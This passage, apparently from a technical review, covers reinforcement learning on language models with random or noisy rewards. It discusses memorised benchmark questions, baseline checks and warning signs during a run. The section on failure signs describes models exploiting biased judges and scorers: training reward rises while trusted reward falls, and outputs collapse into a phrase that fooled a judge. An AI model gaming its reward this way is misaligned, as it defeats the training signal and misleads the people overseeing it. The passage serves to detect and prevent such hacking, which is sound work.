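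Another explanation is that the model had memorised the test questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, *Reasoning or Memorization?* found steady gains only with accurate rewards. But *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards can still work without leaked questions if the model is already good at the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the tokens followed an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint's accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the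 effect isn't limited to Qwen.

When someone tests a correction, the size of the gain from random rewards matters more than its cause. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than coin tosses did, so a correction's gain of two to five points could easily come from something other than better use of the reward. A random-reward run with the same settings, repeated over several seeds, shows how much of the gain doesn't depend on information in the reward. The starting score also needs checking, because a poor prompt or answer format can make the untrained model look weaker than it is. For this reason, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results. Testing the untrained model with a few good prompts avoids counting that difference as learning.

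### Signs of failure during a run

Plotting the trusted reward next to the training reward gives the most useful warning. If the training reward rises while the trusted reward stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the scorer. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, which used the model's own majority answer as the reference, the share of correctly assigned rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another study, models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases that the researchers had built into a judge. Checking every few hundred steps could therefore be too late.

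Other signs are visible in the answers and the weights:

- **The answers become alike.** Against one vulnerable judge, 94% of a model's outputs shrank to the phrase "Thought Process:". Against another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.
- **Answer length reaches its limit.** In the token experiment of Tian and colleagues, GRPO's answers reached it by step 235, while the measured reward was still climbing.
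- **The weights fall towards zero.** The reward then has little influence, and a drift penalty can hold the model in place. Training looks stable because the model is hardly learning.
- **A few answers or groups hold most of the weight.** The update then depends on very little data. In their medical experiment, Tian and colleagues logged an effective group size, which counts how many equally weighted answers would carry the same information. It stayed between 11.3 and 15.2 out of 16.

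The entropy of the model's token choices is a less dependable signal, because Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve both in runs where entropy rose and in runs where it fell.

When the training and trusted rewards diverge, the trainer should return to the checkpoint with the best trusted score and repair the scorer before continuing. Mixing in some trusted rewards without repairing the scorer may not be enough. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, using a trusted checker every tenth step meant that progress was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing a collapse required the trusted checker every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the phrase that had fooled the original checker.
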